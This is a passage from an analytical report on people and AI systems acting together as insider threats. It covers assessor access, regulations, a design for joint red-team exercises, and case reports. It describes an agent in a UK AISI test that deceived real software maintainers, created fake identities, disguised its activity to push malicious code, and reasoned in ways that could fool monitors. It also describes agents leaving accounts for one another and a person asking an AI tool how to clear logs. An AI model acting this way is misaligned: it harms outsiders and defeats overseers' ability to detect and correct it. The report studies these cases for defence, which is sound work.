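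Embedded assessors are insiders too. OpenAI reviews and approves each Transluce employee who will work there, checking for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. A company has to vet people who will see its secrets, but vetting also gives it some influence over who assesses it. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes one conflict of interest.

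Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz made the same complaint but welcomed the choice of assessors. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo Research's pilot, which may have left Apollo unable to answer its main questions. If assessors can't determine whether a model acts on its own against its developer, they are unlikely to be able to tell whether it does so with human help.

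More access alone would not be enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or refute developers' safety claims. This is a sensible way to focus a short assessment, but if a developer makes no claim about accomplices, assessors have nothing to test on that point. They could ask the developer for one, such as a claim that no single employee can help an agent get an unsafe change into a shared system.

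Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay protects users when the problem is a software flaw. But if the finding concerns an employee, that person could use the delay to remove evidence, so the company should limit who hears about the finding in advance.

### What the rules require

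The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to treating people and models together. Companies sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's security chapter counts a model that copies itself out of the company or sabotages the company as an insider threat. Signatories must check the backgrounds of people who could access unreleased weights and run models in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can access.

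Each of these measures deals with only one of the two insiders, since background checks screen people and sandboxes contain models. A company could meet both requirements without asking what would happen if an employee with a clean record loosened a model's sandbox.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. This includes how they protect unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company, and how they handle the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. The law lists these items separately and does not require developers to connect them.

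The law's definition of catastrophic risk could also cause a problem when an employee has guided the model. One part covers cyberattacks and certain serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, so a developer could argue that the employee's involvement took the event outside this part. Another part, which covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, may well still apply. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which should help when someone suspects a colleague of assisting a model.

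New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a serious safety incident. A company may struggle to tell within three days whether an employee helped a model, so an early report should probably leave that question open. None of the three sets of rules specifically requires a developer to assess or test a person and an AI system acting together.

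### What a joint exercise would have to specify

A company could start such tests without waiting for a law. They would examine that company's actual defences, so they would not need a comparison group, unlike the trial with separate human, model and team conditions. They would need an agreement beforehand on roles, knowledge, limits and scoring.

One tester would have an ordinary employee's account. The company's usual agent, instructed to cooperate, could play the AI, or a second tester could do so with only the agent's permissions. Using the real agent shows what current models will do, while using a second tester gives a better idea of what a more capable model might do. As in the banking schemes, a small control team would supervise, and the defenders would not know about the exercise. The control team should not include anyone who normally reviews the agent's work, because they would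 know what to look for.

The organisers of a red-team exercise would have to decide whether the tester and the model each know what the other wants, which determines whether the tester plays a willing or an unwitting accomplice. They should also record what the pair knows about monitoring, since an employee of five years knows far more than a new contractor. Afterwards, they should check whether the model recognised the test, a possibility that was one of METR's main worries about Anthropic's audit.

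The target of a red-team exercise should be harmless, such as a marked file with no real contents. The exercise also needs to stay off outside systems, especially after a model attacked a real software project during a British government test in July 2026. The testers should not bribe or threaten real employees or use their private lives against them. The control team needs the power to stop the exercise, and should step in if the defenders begin to suspect an innocent colleague. Reviewers should not be punished if the testers fool them.

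**Scoring.** The organisers should score detection separately from full containment, which requires stopping both the employee and the AI agent. Suppose the defenders notice 15 of 20 attempts, but in six of those they suspend the employee and leave the agent running with the same permissions. They have detected 75 per cent of the attempts and fully contained 45 per cent. The organisers should also record each leg-up, how long the defenders took, and how many innocent people they suspected.

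## Case reports of people and AI acting together

People have used AI against employers that trusted them, and at least one AI system has tried to get help from strangers. There are few public cases, and in most of them either the person or the model did nearly all the work. Joint red-team exercises are still mostly a proposal.

### Two fired contractors

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a company in Washington, D.C., that supplies software to more than 45 US federal agencies and stores data for some of them. Bloomberg identified it as Opexus, according to The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info*. On 18 February 2025, the company fired both men in an online meeting after discovering that Sohaib had a criminal conviction. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives prosecutors' timeline of the next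 hour and a half.

| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | The company disables Sohaib's account and remote connection, but not Muneeb's |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to log in and fails. Muneeb succeeds and tells him |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb locks other users out of a government database and deletes it |
| 4:58 p.m. | He deletes a Department of Homeland Security database |
| 4:59 p.m. | He asks an AI tool how to clear system logs after deleting databases |
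| 5:14 p.m. | The brothers talk about a likely police raid |
| 5:44 p.m. | Muneeb asks the AI tool a second question about clearing logs |
| 5:52 p.m. | About 96 databases are gone |
| 6:22 p.m. | He starts copying about 1,800 files from another agency to a USB drive |

Three days later, a co-conspirator wiped both brothers' company laptops. Police arrested the brothers in December 2025. Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's web page for victims, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. The wire fraud was a separate scheme involving stolen passwords. In May, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and illegally possessing a firearm, according to the department's announcement, *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, which gave 9 September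 as his sentencing date. The victims' page, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026 but does not name the brother to be sentenced.

Both brothers meant to harm the company and its customers, and nothing suggests that the AI tool had an aim of its own. They were therefore guided insiders, but the guidance may have mattered very little. Prosecutors allege that the brothers used the tool when they did not know the database commands they needed. However, both questions quoted in the indictment are about clearing logs, and Muneeb asked the first one three minutes after deleting his first database. He had also worked at the company for sixteen months and already had a conviction for breaking into a protected computer. He could probably have found the same instructions with a search engine.

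The tool may have helped more with the rest of the attack. The speed of the deletions, 96 databases in 56 minutes or one every 35 seconds, is not good evidence of AI help, because someone who can delete one database can usually delete the next in the same way. Prosecutors seem to have given the AI less emphasis as the case went on. The Justice Department's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases* has a paragraph on the first question, but the announcement of Sohaib's conviction does not mention AI.

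The brothers failed to conceal what they had done. According to the indictment, they deleted event logs, but investigators could still date most of their actions to the minute. Prosecutors also used the two questions to the AI as evidence, listing both among the acts that furthered the conspiracy. Köbis and colleagues had warned that instructing a machine may leave more evidence than asking a person, as it did in this case.

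A refusal from the AI tool would probably have changed little. The first question was the more suspicious one, but at least two databases were already gone when Muneeb asked it. The second question did not mention deleting databases, and administrators clear logs for ordinary reasons.

The safeguards that failed did not involve AI. Both brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into government computers, and the company hired them anyway, apparently without knowing about Sohaib's record. When it fired them, it shut out one brother but left the other connected. Because they were working together, this was as bad as leaving both connected. They had already pooled their access once, on 1 February, when Muneeb asked for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with a federal agency and Sohaib looked it up for him.

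Noticing that 96 databases were missing did not require sophisticated monitoring. The Record, citing Bloomberg, reports that some agencies permanently lost all the public records requests dated 14 to 18 February, and that another lost a month's worth. Older records presumably survived in backups, which, like the physical limits on RobotCorp's robots, work regardless of who the adversary is.

### Remote workers with false identities

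The Akhters already had trusted access when they turned to AI, but other people have used AI to gain it. Anthropic (2025) reported that North Korean operatives had used its Claude models to win and keep remote jobs at large US technology companies. The models helped them create false identities. They also helped them communicate with employers and do tasks for which they lacked the skills, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude used in extortion, fraud schemes*.

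The workers intended to deceive their employers, but usually not to sabotage them. *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (2025), by Okta, which sells login and identity software, describes the main aim as raising money for a government under heavy sanctions. US agencies have also found several cases of someone using the access for espionage or extortion. An employer may therefore receive months of acceptable work from a person who has no right to be there, and the occasional spy will look much like the other workers.

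In most hybrid teams, the person would supply the legitimacy and the model the knowledge. In the North Korean job schemes, the model helps with both by making a false applicant believable and then doing part of the job. Daily Sabah notes that North Korean workers historically went through years of training. If a model can supply missing skills day by day, more people can hold such jobs. But the schemes are older than capable chatbots, so AI can explain only part of the problem.

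Some of the help still has to come from people. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who had pleaded guilty, to eight and a half years in prison. She had kept company laptops at her home to make North Korean workers appear to be in the United States, in a fraud that affected more than 300 companies. A chatbot could not have provided a home address, and the address also tied the scheme to someone American police could arrest.

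Vetting was the safeguard that failed. Interviews and work samples test whether an applicant can do the job, and someone who gets answers from a model may pass them. Heavy use of AI is a poor warning sign because many honest employees also use it heavily. Checking that the person who turns up for work is the one named on the application should still help, because it does not depend on how well they perform.

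Anthropic discovered this activity on its own service. An AI company can see the conversations behind an employee's work but not the job itself, and the employer usually can't see the conversations. Each may therefore have only part of the evidence, and that part may not look alarming, because people regularly ask chatbots for help with job applications and employers regularly hire contractors they have never met.

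### An agent that tried to win over a software maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to make strangers its unwitting accomplices during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was measuring how well models could attack a small simulated network, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

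In the worst run, the instructions mistakenly told Mythos 5 that the intended solution was off limits. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the model first tried methods within the rules. When these failed, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project that it thought the test network relied on. The project's developers had no connection to the test.

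Mythos 5 could write the code, but a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes a project accepts, had to approve it. The model emailed the maintainers while pretending to be human. An outside developer ran some of its code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that the code was malicious. Mythos 5 objected ("I don't think your warning is fair"), edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and created a second false identity to vouch for the change. The maintainers did not accept the change. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's analysis, reports that the model was still pressing them when it reached its processing limit and the run ended.

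Nobody at AISI intended an attack on real people, and the maintainers were only protecting their project. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its task, which is less sinister than sabotage, but the model still lied repeatedly. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and had not previously seen a model deceive real people in this way, in an incident or an internal test.

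The case fits the description of a careless operator with a misdirected agent fairly well. AISI contributed the internet access and the faulty instructions, and the agent contributed skill and persistence. AISI accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". The software developer Simon Willison was not at all surprised by the outcome, because AISI had switched off the filters and had not restricted the agents' network access. But the faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs agents behaved this way even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

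The second false identity is especially relevant to review inside a company. If an agent can invent a colleague, a rule that two people must support a change gives no protection. A reviewer therefore needs to know that any colleague who endorses a change exists and has looked at it.

The attack failed because people were cautious, and AISI described the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases. The agent did not break out of its isolated environment, but it had little need to because AISI had already given it internet access. AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the tests. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

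Some of the agents also helped each other. One left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Anyone investigating an agent's misconduct should therefore also check what it left for other agents.

### Whether the model recognised that the people were real

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainers as simulated characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined how well the model had supported this conclusion. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation. Separately, they asked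 it whether an attack would harm a real person.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the rules, but it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The model's answers to direct questions were therefore a poor guide to its behavior. An employee who relies on an agent's answer about whether a plan is safe could be misled in the same way.

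Mythos 5 also gave invalid reasons for regarding the maintainer as simulated, more often than any other model in the comparison. Every invalid reason the researchers found, from any model, favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues regard this as a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue the task. They add that such reasoning can mislead monitors. In a separate incident, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's stated reasons made its actions look acceptable. The same reasons might well convince a human reviewer.

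Anthropic's replays of the attack at first seem to conflict with AISI's result. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from early points, but in only 13 per cent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might come to harm. Similar information made little difference in replays that started after the attack was under way. The model stopped by itself in 2 per cent of these, and in 5 per cent when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" explains why the model rarely stopped.

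The difference in timing could explain why the two sets of results differ, since AISI resumed the run when the model was about to submit its code and may already have been committed to its plan. The two organisations also edited different parts of the record, so timing may not be the only reason. If timing is the main reason, an employee who objects to an agent's plan at the start has a much better chance of stopping it than one who objects halfway through.

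The maintainers in the replays were simulated, so a model that described them that way was correct, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. They think their main findings about Mythos 5 still hold.

They then tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the other six models in 8 per cent or fewer. Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5 but were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Nobody can yet tell how much of the improvement is due to that suspicion.

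The models' reasons for not attacking are more informative about human-AI teams than their attack rates are. Opus 5 and several others mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or against the rules. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical barriers, such as being unable to open an account. A human accomplice could remove many of these barriers in minutes. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in these scenarios, but this is weak evidence about what it would do with a person's help.

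### People who act on a model's behalf

The maintainers refused to help Mythos 5, but other people have taken a model's side of their own accord. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was testing the company's language model LaMDA, came to believe it was sentient. He raised this claim inside Google, which rejected it. In June he published edited conversations with the model and spoke to the *Washington Post*. He also said LaMDA had asked him for a lawyer and that he had invited one to talk to it. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

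Lemoine intended to protect LaMDA, which he considered a person, but there is no good evidence that LaMDA intended anything. It produced fluent replies, and some of his questions invited it to talk about being sentient. Lemoine contributed much more, since he had access to an unreleased system, the credibility of a Google engineer, and contacts outside the company. Google's confidentiality rules failed to keep the conversations private, but the company never lost control of LaMDA. The case came to light because Lemoine wanted people to know about it.

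More recent campaigns have involved customers instead of employees. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the earlier model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had become attached to GPT-4o and protested publicly, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. The users wanted to keep a product, or in some cases a companion, and GPT-4o's only role was that its manner had attracted them. OpenAI could monitor the model throughout and decided for itself when to retire it.

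Neither Lemoine nor these users evaded oversight. One way to tell advocacy from evasion is to ask whether the operators still know what is happening and can still act on it. The last two rows of the table are hypothetical.

| What the person does | Do the operators know? | Can they still intervene? | Type of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns to keep a model in service | Yes | Yes | Lawful advocacy |
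| Publishes confidential conversations with a model | Yes, once published | Yes | Breach of an employer's rules, but not evasion |
| Hides a model's mistake from the team that runs it | No | Only if they find out another way | Evasion |
| Secretly gives a model access that its operators refused | No | Perhaps not in time | Evasion |

Sympathy for a model doesn't determine whether an employee will help it evade oversight, since an employee who cares nothing for it may still hide its mistakes to meet a deadline. If a company treated all sympathy as a security risk, employees would probably hide theirs, making it harder to deal with.

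Breaking confidentiality is sometimes legitimate too, which is why California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers. Lemoine went to the press, and such laws often treat that differently from reporting to a regulator. A company investigating someone like him should still ask whether the disclosure reduced its ability to supervise the model.

An open campaign could weaken oversight indirectly by making a company reluctant to switch off an unsafe model. Companies and governments face this kind of public pressure on many other subjects and can respond to it in public, but they have no such chance when someone secretly helps a model. No published case seems to involve an employee who knowingly helped a misaligned model evade its operators.

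### The limits of case reports

Like the records of human insiders, these reports cover only cases that somebody noticed. The Akhters deleted 96 databases within an hour, and Mythos 5 argued in public with people who suspected it. A guided insider who copied a few files slowly, or a reviewer who quietly approved whatever an agent submitted, would be much less likely to appear in a court record.

Even a deliberate search can miss cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems without permission. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which Anthropic found only while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. This is reassuring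 about Anthropic's own tests, but the scans could not cover an employee at another company who asks a chatbot for help at home.

The number of runs in the AISI test is known, so a rate can be calculated. Mythos 5 took actions affecting outsiders in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. If the runs were independent, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be between 11 and 35 per cent, but they were not fully independent because some agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. The rate was also measured on a hard task with open internet access and the filters off, and is specific to those conditions.

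The people who report these cases usually have a stake in them. Prosecutors want convictions, AI companies that publish threat reports want to appear vigilant, and Okta sells products that check identities. AISI was investigating a failure in its own test. Anthropic's first public statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), focused on the testing and stressed the need to discuss "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". In October, after its own analysis, the company shifted the emphasis to the model and called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

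AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses that agree on the main events. Two accounts are better than one, but both organisations worked from the same transcripts and discussed their findings with each other. AISI is giving METR access for an independent review, which could test the conclusions they share. The Akhter case has a different strength, since Sohaib's defence could challenge the evidence in court. But a jury can convict someone of conspiracy without deciding how much an AI tool helped, so the verdict doesn't settle that question.

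None of the cases has a comparison group, so the importance of each party is a matter of judgement. The table gives a rough assessment of what would probably have happened without one of the parties.

| Case | Without the AI | Without the human help |
|---|---|---|
| The Akhters | The brothers would have deleted the databases anyway | No attack |
| North Korean remote workers | Fewer workers could have won or kept the jobs | Nobody to hire |
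| The Mythos 5 test | No attack on the project | This happened: the attack failed because nobody approved the code |
| Lemoine and LaMDA | No dispute | The conversations would have stayed private |

The remote-worker cases come closest to a team in which the person and the AI each supply something the other lacks. They also have the least public detail about individual workers, so it is hard to say how many would have failed without AI.

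Investigators could make future case reports more useful by recording the AI's part more fully. The Akhter indictment quotes Muneeb's questions but not the tool's answers, so a reader can't tell whether the tool refused, gave correct instructions or gave bad ones. The indictment also doesn't describe what else he tried before asking. Prosecutors could publish a short summary of both without revealing any method.
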